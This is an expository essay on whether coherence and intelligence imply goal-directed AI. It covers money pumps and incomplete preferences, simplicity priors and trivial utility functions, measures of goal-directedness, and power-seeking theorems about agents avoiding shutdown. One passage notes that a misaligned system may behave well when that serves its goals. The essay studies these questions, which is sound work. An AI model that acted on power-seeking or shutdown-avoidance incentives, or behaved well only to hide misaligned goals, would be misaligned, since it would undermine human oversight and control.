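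Thornley's interest in preference gaps comes from the problem of keeping AI systems under control. An agent with a preference gap between being switched off early and running longer might not give up even a little to influence which happens. He thinks researchers overlooked this approach because they believed coherence arguments had ruled it out.

### Two people and one pizza

Wentworth once agreed that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off. But he and David Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent can do better by completing its preferences. Their example of such an agent is two friends who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

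| Utility of each topping | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| For John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| For David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of those. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on half of evenings they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes, David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both agree in advance to give up these vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

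If the second kind of evening is three times as common, the same deal would reduce David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. He would do better to give up his veto at random, only a third of the time. They would then have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni would replace mushroom on a quarter of evenings, and both would gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and some third option. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences.

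*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges several weaknesses in its argument. The friends think about the future when they make the agreement but not when they trade, and the deal may fall through if they expect different offers. Thornley objected in a comment that the argument considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, which he called a myopic veto rule. An agent following this rule accepts only immediate improvements, so it will keep A even when it could swap A for B and then B for A+, a slightly better version of A. He thinks the fault lies in the rule rather than in the gaps in the agent's preferences.

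As worded, Thornley's policy doesn't prevent that mistake either. An agent that keeps A hasn't previously turned anything down, so the policy allows this. To avoid the mistake, the agent needs to compare whole plans.

### Choosing between plans

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule that does this, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent first rules out any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan, along with any it finds exactly as good as one it has ruled out. If several plans remain, it avoids those that are worse than a plan that was available earlier. In the egg example, taking A− is worse than the original option, A, so the agent takes the album. In the case with A+, keeping A is worse than the plan that ends with A+, so the agent doesn't keep A.

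Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains. The proofs require that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. They cover agents who choose the plan that looks best at each step and agents who reason backwards from their own later choices. For the second group, the proofs also hold under uncertainty. This result counters the claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies.

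An agent with incomplete preferences might avoid sure losses but could still gradually come to act as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. Petersen proves limits on how far trammelling can go for agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. If no new options appear, trammelling doesn't happen.

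A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that the proposal only moves all the trammelling to the beginning. The egg and album example partly supports this objection. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two earlier choices the agent faces. On heads it can have the egg with a dollar or the album, and on tails the egg alone or the album. If it plans to take the album on heads and the egg on tails, it has an even chance of the album or the egg alone. If it plans to take the egg with a dollar on heads and the album on tails, it has an even chance of the album or the egg with a dollar, which is better. So an agent that plans ahead and satisfies independence won't make the first pair of choices, which no utility function could fit.

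When the odds are uneven, the agent can make the same kind of improvement by randomising, as the friends did with their pizza. An agent that made a single plan covering every situation it might face would therefore behave as though it had settled on one utility function at the start. But its preferences wouldn't determine which one, and a machine that can't foresee every situation need not behave this way. Wentworth and Petersen are both partly right. Gaps in an agent's preferences don't force it into sure losses, but enough foresight can make an agent with gaps look like an expected-utility maximiser.

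### Whether past offers should matter

Gustafsson gives a further argument for completeness, which aims to show that preferences with gaps can force an agent to accept a loss. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. At the second decision in the original pump, the egg with a dollar (A) is no longer available, so taking the egg alone (A−) can't be irrational. But it was irrational to turn down A and then take A−. Gustafsson also assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, so turning down A must have been the mistake. It follows that an agent should always take A when the alternative is a later choice between A− and B. He then uses this requirement to build a pump in which the agent's preferences force every step.

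Thornley answers that predicting an AI's behaviour requires a different assumption, that its choices won't in fact depend on options it can no longer reach. This assumption is false of any AI that follows his policy. Another commenter found Gustafsson's requirement implausible in itself, because an agent that can avoid the worse option when the time comes has no need to avoid the situation. The commenter added that a tiny risk of a slightly worse banana is no reason to prefer a banana to an apple if the two were never tied.

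Whether avoiding sure losses requires complete preferences therefore depends largely on whether an agent may consider options it has turned down. People often think this is reasonable, as Maurice did when he cared whether staying at home meant turning down a trip to the mountains. If Thornley's reply succeeds, it also weakens the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

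The philosopher Adam Bales is more sympathetic to the money pump for completeness. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), he accepts that there are exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds none for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never accept even a tiny risk of C for a chance of A. It may pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk. The agent isn't certain to lose anything, though this may look foolish, because each penny buys a reduction in a risk it cares about. Bales thinks a machine designed to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

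According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Bales also denies that AI will avoid exploitation, and denies that we could predict an agent's behaviour just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. People usually expect AI to avoid exploitation for the reason Yudkowsky gave, that strong optimisation would remove dominated behaviour. But a commenter under Thornley's post noted that a machine good at forecasting could avoid most money pumps without changing its preferences, and that any remaining losses might be small compared with its gains. On prediction, Bales suggests that finding out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than refining the formal model of how it decides.

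No argument in this dispute could supply those goals, because every loss in it is a loss by preferences the agent already has. The agent with the egg loses something only if it wants the dollar. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can't end up with something it likes less than what it had. Neither can an agent with a gap between every two outcomes, even though it violates completeness. A trader could take all the money either agent has without giving it a reason to change.

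## Assuming that an agent's values are simple

Shah thinks the argument from superintelligence to goals "goes through fine" if we also assume that the agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. In his comment on Grace's post, he argues that an agent with simple values is very unlikely to be maximising the utility function that makes the twitching robot's movements optimal. But he thinks that anyone who makes these two assumptions has assumed goal-directedness from the start.

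The original argument does not show that the agent wants anything, so we first assume that it does. We then assume that its values are simple, which limits what it might want. Without this second assumption, the agent might care only about making exactly the movements it makes, and knowing that it cares about something would not help us predict its next movement.

Shah treats a stored utility function as a likely sign of goals because such a function has to be fairly simple. A function that counts apples fits on one line, but one that assigns an unrelated number to every possible sequence of 100 left or right moves would need 2^100 numbers, or about 10^30, which is more than any memory could hold. This argument applies only to machines that store a utility function, and neither the VNM axioms nor intelligence requires a machine to store one.

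### Description length

We can measure how simple an object x is by its description length K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a fixed programming language. A list of 100 moves to the left has a very short program, such as "left, 100 times". Most lists of 100 left or right moves have no such short program. There are 2^100 of these lists but fewer than 2^90 programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand has a program that short.

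A simplicity prior assigns each hypothesis x a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)) before anyone observes the agent, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Each extra bit therefore halves the probability. Drawing every utility at random instead would not favor utility functions with short descriptions.

Whether this prior rules out trivial utility functions depends on how long they are. The trivial function U for a policy π gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to anything else. If π always picks a definite action from a finite list, we can work out the length of U from two conversions.

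1. Take the shortest program for π. To compute U(h, a), run the program on history h, then output 1 if the result is a and 0 otherwise. The added instructions take the same number of bits, c₁, for every policy, so K(U) ≤ K(π) + c₁.
2. Take the shortest program for U. To find what π does after h, compute U(h, a) for each action a and output the action that scores 1. These instructions also take a fixed number of bits, c₂, so K(π) ≤ K(U) + c₂.

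Therefore |K(U) − K(π)| ≤ c, where c is the larger of c₁ and c₂. A policy and its trivial utility function have the same description length up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use both conversions in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* to reach a result about inferring what people want.

A simplicity prior counts heavily against the trivial function for 100 random twitches, which takes about 100 bits to specify, but it doesn't count against the one for "always twitch left", which takes only a few. Shah's example therefore works for a robot that twitches at random but not for one that always twitches the same way.

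A simplicity prior even makes constant twitching more probable than the goals that people worry about, such as making paperclips. A utility function that counts paperclips has to specify what a paperclip is, which takes far more bits than specifying "left". The argument therefore also needs the assumption that the agent's values are about the world.

One writer proposed treating a short description as a sign that a policy is goal-directed. A commenter replied that always choosing action A has an extremely short description but isn't goal-directed. The writer agreed, because such an agent does nothing to ensure it can still choose A if something goes wrong. A participant suggested also requiring that a goal concern more than the agent's own output, which the writer agreed was a useful distinction here. This requirement would rule out constant twitching as a goal, but it is separate from simplicity.

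### Comparing a goal with a list of moves

Simplicity is more useful once there is behaviour to explain. Suppose an observer watches an agent make 100 choices between left and right, and a goal that takes 20 bits to state predicts them all. The observer knows the environment and already has a program that works out the best move for any goal. The alternative is a 100-bit list of the moves. Both hypotheses predict the behaviour with certainty, so only their priors differ, and the odds in favour of the goal are

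2^(−20) / 2^(−100) = 2^80,

or about 10^24 to one.

The goal can still be the more probable explanation if the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the agent makes the best move for the goal 90 times out of 100, and the observer expects it to do so 90% of the time. The probability of its exact moves is then 0.9^90 × 0.1^10, or about 2^(−47). This adds 47 bits to the goal's 20, for a total of 67, compared with 100 for the list, so the goal is still more probable by about nine billion to one. If the moves are random, the goal predicts them no better than a coin toss, which adds 100 bits instead of 47 and makes the list more probable by about a million to one.

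Suppose an agent moves left 100 times. Suppose also that the rule "always move left" takes 5 bits to describe, the goal of moving left as often as possible takes 10, and the goal of getting as far left as possible takes 20.

| Behaviour | Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits for wrong predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 moves that serve a goal | The goal | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| | A list | 100 | 0 | 100 |
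| The same, with ten mistakes | The goal | 20 | 47 | 67 |
| | A list | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 random moves | A goal | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| | A list | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 moves to the left | "Always move left" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| | Wanting to move left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| | Wanting to get far left | 20 | 0 | 20 |

For the last agent, the odds favour the rule over a desire to move left by 32 to one, and over a desire to get far left by about 33,000 to one. Watching a million more moves to the left wouldn't change either figure, because all three hypotheses predict every move. But a change of circumstances can distinguish a goal from a rule, as with the two tic-tac-toe programs. If a barrier blocked the agent's way and it could get past only by first stepping right, an agent that wants to get far left would step right, while one that follows the rule would keep pushing against the barrier.

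### Why computing time matters

The 80-bit advantage in the first comparison is over a list of every move. But the agent's behaviour can also be described more briefly, by giving the goal and a program that finds the best moves for it. Suppose that program, including a description of the environment, takes 1,000 bits. If an agent makes a million ideal choices in pursuit of a 20-bit goal, its behaviour can then be described in at most about 1,020 bits. The goal is about a million bits shorter than the list of choices, but at most about 1,000 bits shorter than the shortest description of the same behaviour.

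If computing time is unlimited, a program can find the best policy for any goal by trying every possible policy. When the goal and the environment both have short descriptions, there is therefore always an optimal policy with a short description. For example, measured by description length, a superb chess player's moves are hardly more complex than the rules of chess.

Limits on computation make the difference much larger. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. By this measure, trying all 2^100 lists of 100 moves adds about 100 bits, as much as writing out the best list. If there is no quicker way to find that list, describing the behaviour takes at least about 100 bits, while stating the goal still takes only 20.

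A commenter illustrated this with a hypothetical chess program like AlphaZero. The code that recognises checkmate takes 100 bytes, the code that trains the program takes 50,000, and the trained neural network takes a billion. If computing time doesn't matter, 50,000 bytes are enough to describe the player, because a program could spend a year training the network and then run it. But someone who has to predict the next move this afternoon would need either the billion bytes or the 100-byte goal and some skill at chess.

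One of Leike's co-authors used computational limits to argue that intelligence strongly suggests at least some goal-directed behaviour. In principle, a policy can assign an unrelated action to every history, but a machine would then need a lookup table with an entry for each one. If the machine receives one of two signals at each step, there are 2^300 (about 10^90) possible histories after 300 steps, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The co-author concluded that policies that are effectively random over histories are probably physically impossible to build.

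Shah replied that people could still build the randomly twitching robot, though he agreed with the broader point. The robot needs only a list of 300 moves or a random number generator, rather than a huge table, because its moves don't depend on what it observes. The lookup-table argument shows that any machine people can build must act on something much shorter than a full table. That could be a goal, but also a rule such as turning right at every wall.

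### Telling agents from devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison between goals and rules into a working test. An observer can describe a system as a device, by how it responds to inputs, or as an agent, by what it is trying to achieve. The test starts with a 50% probability for each description and uses Bayes' rule to update on what the system does.

Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict. By contrast, the Go program AlphaGo includes a neural network that can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would have to list an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network is therefore easier to describe in terms of goals, but it only reacts to the board, so it would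 not count as caring under the planning account.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a rule that sets its next move based on what is in front of it and the direction it last moved. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, there are 4^24, or nearly 300 trillion, possible rules. Described as an agent, the triangle tries to reach one of the balloons. Both kinds of description allow for mistakes.

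| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to one |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Almost certain |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to one |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 were enough | Agent | About 98,000 to one |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 92% |

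The inefficient route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one. The blue route is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach, so a simple rule would be unlikely to lead there. A rule for turning predicts the wall-following triangle's moves better than any of the four goals does, even though the triangle might seem to want to avoid walls.

The result can also depend on which goals the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for another. The agent description is favored by about 700 trillion to one if an agent can change its goal along the way, but the device description is favored if the agent must keep the same goal throughout. The experiment included only goals about reaching balloons, so it doesn't show whether simplicity alone would exclude trivial utility functions.

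The theoretical version of the test, which uses a simplicity prior over all programs, has the same problem as the million-choice example. If the prior ignores computing time, anyone can describe an agent as a device by adding a fixed-length program that works out what the agent would do. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also penalises slow programs. But if the penalty applies to every step a device computes and not to an agent's planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating for this, for example by doubling the number of bits counted for each goal. The boundary between agents and devices then depends partly on how large a penalty the observer chooses.

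### When the goal is simpler than the behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that handles constant twitching better. A policy scores well if its goal is much simpler than any policy that achieves the goal equally well. More exactly, π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

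for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π according to U and ζ. C measures complexity, and in the version with limited computation it counts running time and memory as well as program length. D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a simplicity prior over environments.

Suppose a goal takes 20 bits to specify and the beliefs take 30. If every policy that achieves the goal as well as the agent's own takes at least 500 bits, the agent scores at least 500 − 20 − 30 = 450. If the agent twitches at random, its trivial utility function takes about as many bits as its policy, so that function gives it a score of about 0. If it always twitches left, its policy takes only a few bits, so no goal can be much simpler and it again scores about 0.

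A commenter objected that a short wrapper can turn any policy into a utility function, which adds very little complexity. Kosoy answered that even this addition is very large by the standard of the measure, which requires the goal to be much simpler than the policy.

Kosoy first thought the definition would work only with limits on computation, but later found a version without them. In this version, the agent's beliefs can be a simplicity prior over every environment a program can simulate. No program can compute that prior exactly, so this version avoids the earlier 1,020-bit bound. No program can compute a perfectly goal-directed policy in this version either, so the version with limits is closer to real machines.

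A high score still doesn't show that an agent cares about the world. A machine that receives a large number and prints its prime factors would score well, though its goal concerns only the numbers it prints. Finding the factors can take an enormous amount of computing but checking them is quick, so any successful policy needs much more computing than the utility function. Like Shah's route planner, the machine does something difficult without needing any preference about whether someone switches it off.

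### A mouse and its cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid trivial utility functions by restricting what a goal can be about. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), builds on Dennett's predictive account. For each level of success an agent could have at a goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent does, and compare it with a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely:

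MEG = average of [log(probability the goal model gives the action) − log(1/number of actions)].

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The model's average log probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

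A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so a goal about cheese predicts its moves no better than random guessing, and its MEG is 0. But if the goal can be about where the mouse ends up, "be on the left" predicts every move, and its MEG is the maximum, 0.69. If the goal can be about the agent's own actions, every policy that always picks a definite action gets the maximum, as long as the observer allows a wide enough range of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text. They note that researchers could penalise complex utility functions instead of excluding actions. Constant twitching would then keep its short, trivial utility function, which excluding actions would remove.

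In a small experiment, MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG for agents on a 4 × 10 grid where wind sometimes blew them towards a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as the agents' actions became more random. Adding goal squares also lowered ideal agents' MEG with respect to the true goal, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent has a goal. But MEG stayed higher when the researchers searched a range of possible goals. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so assuming they wanted only those squares predicted their behaviour better than assuming their actual goal.

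The researcher must be able to run different policies in the environment, not just observe the agent. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one different action at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a network's internal workings might eventually reveal which variables matter to it and whether its goal would persist if circumstances changed.

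Others disagree about how much this would help. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively from either behaviour or internal mechanisms. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence, partly because a system with misaligned goals may behave well when that serves those goals. An observer could then predict its behaviour from a goal it doesn't have.

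### Wanting nothing, or wanting the opposite

So far the observer has assumed that an agent with a goal pursues it reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption because they want to infer what people value, and people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour.

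Take someone who plays chess fairly well but sometimes blunders. The obvious explanation is that they want to win and plan imperfectly, but several others fit every move equally well:

- They want nothing, and their planner produces these moves whatever they want.
- They want to make exactly these moves, and they choose whichever move has the highest immediate reward.
- They want to avoid exactly these moves, and they choose whichever move has the lowest immediate reward.
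- They want to lose, and they plan as if they wanted the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the first three are almost as simple as any possible explanation. Any explanation of the player's behaviour determines their policy, and short instructions can turn that policy into each of the three. The explanation in which the player wants to lose is about as simple as the one in which they want to win, because it only adds a reversal of the reward and a second reversal in the planner. We therefore can't use a simplicity prior to distinguish an agent's values from their opposite.

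They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the first three, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Past failures to find a simple account of human rationality support this argument but don't prove it.

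The player who wants nothing is the most relevant example for Shah's concession. Such an agent has the simplest possible reward function, so assuming that an agent's values are simple doesn't imply that it has any. Shah has to assume separately that the agent cares about things.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several ways to rule out the odd explanations. Penalizing running time doesn't exclude the player who wants nothing, because just following the policy takes no extra time. The player who wants exactly these moves would take longer if it had to test every possible action against the policy, but a planner that can read the reward function's code could find the policy there and run it directly. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the player who wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's still allows the player who wants exactly these moves. Requiring the two to be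 about equally complex excludes both players, but still allows a mixture that uses one explanation in some situations and the other in the rest.

Kosoy's measure allows a different reply, because it requires the agent to do well by its own utility function. If the chess player wanted to lose, much simpler policies would do better, such as giving away pieces at every opportunity, so that goal would get a low score. MEG, by contrast, is the same for a mouse that always avoids the cheese as for one that always finds it, though MacDermott and colleagues note that they could give the mouse that avoids it a negative score instead.

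Kosoy conjectured that acting on any of the goals that fit a sufficiently intelligent agent would be nearly equally good, and presented this as an alternative to Armstrong's view. A commenter replied that two different utility functions can have the same best policy, so observers still couldn't tell from its behaviour which one the agent has. But Kosoy wanted to find behaviour that would serve the agent's goal, which may not require identifying the goal exactly. Kosoy thinks the formal version is probably false as stated, although a different version might work.

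Armstrong and Mindermann's result seems less damaging for a superintelligence than for people if we assume that the machine pursues its reward competently. This assumption rules out planners that ignore or reverse the reward. If the machine's behaviour is also hard to produce, a short goal can then explain it more simply than the trivial function can. But we have then already assumed that the machine pursues something, which is what Shah meant by assuming goal-directedness from the start.

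Looking inside the agent might provide some of the missing evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She calls either way, but the algorithm she uses to estimate her chances could show which explanation is right. An investigator would still have to establish that the part labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand each other as well as they do because they share assumptions, not learned from behaviour alone, about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational.

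### The choice of language

All these description lengths depend on the programming language. In a language with a single symbol for the twitching robot's list of 100 random moves, the list would take almost no space. Fernandez mentioned a fixed limit on how much a change of language can matter. That limit is the length of a program that translates between the two languages, and it can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which converting between explanations takes few bits, and they say that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

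For complex behaviour, enough observations can outweigh the choice of language. Suppose changing the language can shift the comparison between a 20-bit goal and a list of the agent's choices by 1,000 bits. After 100 choices, that could easily reverse which description is shorter. After a million, the list is so long that the goal is shorter in either language. Kosoy's measure also changes by at most a constant between languages. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can change much more, because some languages give so much weight to environments where any other action leads to permanent disaster that the policy with the highest score always takes the same action.

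If a robot constantly twitches left, observing it for longer doesn't help determine whether it wants to move left. The rule "always move left" and the goal of moving left as often as possible predict the same moves forever, and their descriptions differ in length by only a few bits. The choice of description language can determine which is shorter, and therefore whether a simplicity prior favors the view that the robot wants to move left.

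## What most utility functions would lead an agent to do

Simplicity is one way to narrow down what an agent might want. Another is to treat its utility function as a random draw from some distribution and ask what most of the possible functions would lead the agent to do. If most of them would lead the agent to stay on and keep its options open, an observer can predict that behaviour without knowing the agent's goal.

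*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) turned this idea into theorems. Shah co-wrote the paper, which fits his view that the four-step argument goes wrong at the step before the one about instrumental goals.

### One final state against three

A machine can go left or right. If it goes left, it enters an off state permanently. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in any one of three other states. Each of the four states has a reward, and only the reward of the machine's final state counts. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four states are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

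The rewards don't have to be independent. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and a state to the right gets it in 18. Turner and colleagues call the set of all such reassignments the orbit of a reward function. Whenever a function in the orbit favours going left, swapping the off state's reward with that of a state on the right produces one that favours going right, so the functions that favour left can never outnumber the others.

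"Most" has a weak meaning in these theorems. An action tends to be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many functions favour it over the alternative as the reverse. Suppose three states are worth 1 and the fourth is worth 0. Rearranging these rewards among the states gives an orbit of four functions, and only the one that gives 0 to the off state favours going right. The other three make both directions optimal, so they give the machine no reason to prefer going right. This orbit still meets the condition for going right, because one function favours it and none favours the alternative. A function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit and favours neither direction.

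The machine also has to care about where it ends up. If it cared only about the next state, it would find one state in each direction and be as likely to go left as right. Turner and colleagues' results about shutdown therefore concern agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost can reach only a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions, including many that don't resemble the game's own score, make it optimal to avoid dying immediately.

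They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average across reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values reward at each step relative to the step before. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The fork's right-hand side has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

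However, the definition of power doesn't guarantee that seeking it is optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 but is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because power measures how much reward a state offers on average, not how often the action leading to it is the better one.

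### The same machine with preferences over histories

The tendency can vanish if the machine's preferences are over histories. Suppose it issues one of two commands, "stop" or "go", at each of three steps. Once it issues "stop", its motors disconnect and its later commands do nothing, but they still count as part of the history. Of the eight possible histories, four begin with "stop" and four with "go". If their utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, the best history is equally likely to begin with either command, so the probability that the machine should stay on falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

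This requires each action to leave the same number of histories open. If a disconnected machine issued no further commands, only four histories would be possible: "stop", "go, stop", "go, go, stop" and "go, go, go". Three of them begin with "go", so the probability would be 3/4 again.

The theorem doesn't apply to the twitching robot because the robot's trivial utility function ranks sequences of its own moves. Of the eight trivial functions for three moves, four make left the optimal first move and four make right the optimal first move. If utility depends only on the state of the world and the moves have no lasting effect on it, no utility function favors either direction.

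### From reward functions to coherent preferences

Alex Turner, the paper's first author, later extended the counting argument to preferences. Suppose an agent's ordering of lotteries satisfies the VNM axioms. If we relabel the outcomes, for example by swapping the agent's attitudes toward the off state and another outcome, the new ordering also satisfies the axioms, because none of them mentions a particular outcome. By the VNM theorem, each ordering corresponds to one utility function, apart from the arbitrary scale, and relabelling the ordering relabels the function in the same way. The proportions from the counting argument therefore also hold for preferences. If a machine at the fork ranks the four final states without ties, 18 of its 24 relabelled orderings make it go right.

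Turner concludes that coherence can be evidence of how an agent will behave. Suppose an observer thinks a machine is as likely to be coherent as not, and that an incoherent machine would choose its direction by tossing a coin. The probability that it goes right is then

½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 0.625.

Learning that the machine is coherent raises to 0.75 the probability that it goes right. But coherence doesn't require the machine to go right, because the six orderings that put the off state first are just as coherent as the other 18.

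The evidence depends on assumptions that don't follow from the axioms. The observer has assumed that the machine ranks final states, which is disputed, and that every relabelling is equally probable. The result also depends on how the observer assumes incoherent machines behave. If they always went right, learning that this machine was coherent would lower the observer's probability that it goes right. And if the machine ranks histories, and equally many histories follow each action, Turner holds that knowing it is coherent doesn't help an observer predict what it will do.

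One researcher thought this could plausibly formalise the difference between goal-directed agents and others, since most coherent preferences over states favour keeping options open and most over histories don't. It works better for describing whole classes of preferences than for testing whether a single agent is goal-directed. For example, a machine that wants above all to be off, and overcomes every obstacle to shutting down, is clearly pursuing a goal but doesn't keep its options open.

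### When extra resources always help

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an earlier model in 2015 that relies on a stronger assumption instead of counting. As Thorstad describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions over a finite number of steps. At each step, the agent divides its resources between regions, and spending them may yield more. The agent doesn't mind draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to do so if it can get more utility from them elsewhere.

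Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region that contains a city, but gets one unit of utility for every tonne of steel it moves to a region where it makes paperclips. Moving ten tonnes there from the city raises its utility by 10. This follows from the agent's own utility function, regardless of what most utility functions favour. But if the paperclip region already has all the steel it can use, another tonne adds no utility, so the agent has no reason to take it.

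The argument therefore works only for agents that can always turn extra resources into extra utility. Extra resources wouldn't help the twitching robot, because it already gets the maximum utility by following its list.

### Three biases in random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's claims about instrumental goals on an imagined superintelligence called Sia. He thinks it fair to ask why an intelligent agent must have desires at all, and whether training for a task would make some desires more likely than others, but he sets both questions aside. He assumes that Sia has desires and that they are a random sample from all possible desires. On this assumption, there is no reason to expect one possible world to satisfy her more than another, and how much she likes one world can't be inferred from how much she likes any other. The worlds are detailed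 enough to include her own choices.

If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, however the choice is set up. Biases appear when there are more acts or when one choice leads to another.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act is certain to lead to a particular world, while each of two others could lead to any of a vast number of worlds. The uncertain acts will have close to average expected utility, because good and bad worlds cancel out. The certain act is best whenever its world is better than average, which is about half the time, and the other two share the remaining half. Gallow doubts that this bias favours technology or self-improvement, because their results are often hard to predict.

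She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of two worlds she now prefers. If she changes them, she gets a third world, in which she has a and different desires. When the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, the third is best one time in three, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

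Finally, Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize on any one of four days, and taking it ends the game. On the first day, taking the prize leads to one possible world and waiting leads to three, so she waits with probability 3/4. Her worlds record her choices, as histories do, but the bias remains here because taking a prize ends her choices early.

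This bias can favour risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology, and thinks the biases he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome. He also points out that an option can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion will pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

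Random desires don't favour or exclude the twitching robot's behaviour. Each of the eight possible sequences of moves is certain to lead to a different world. If the values of those worlds come from the same distribution, Sia has a one-in-eight chance of preferring the robot's sequence to all the others.

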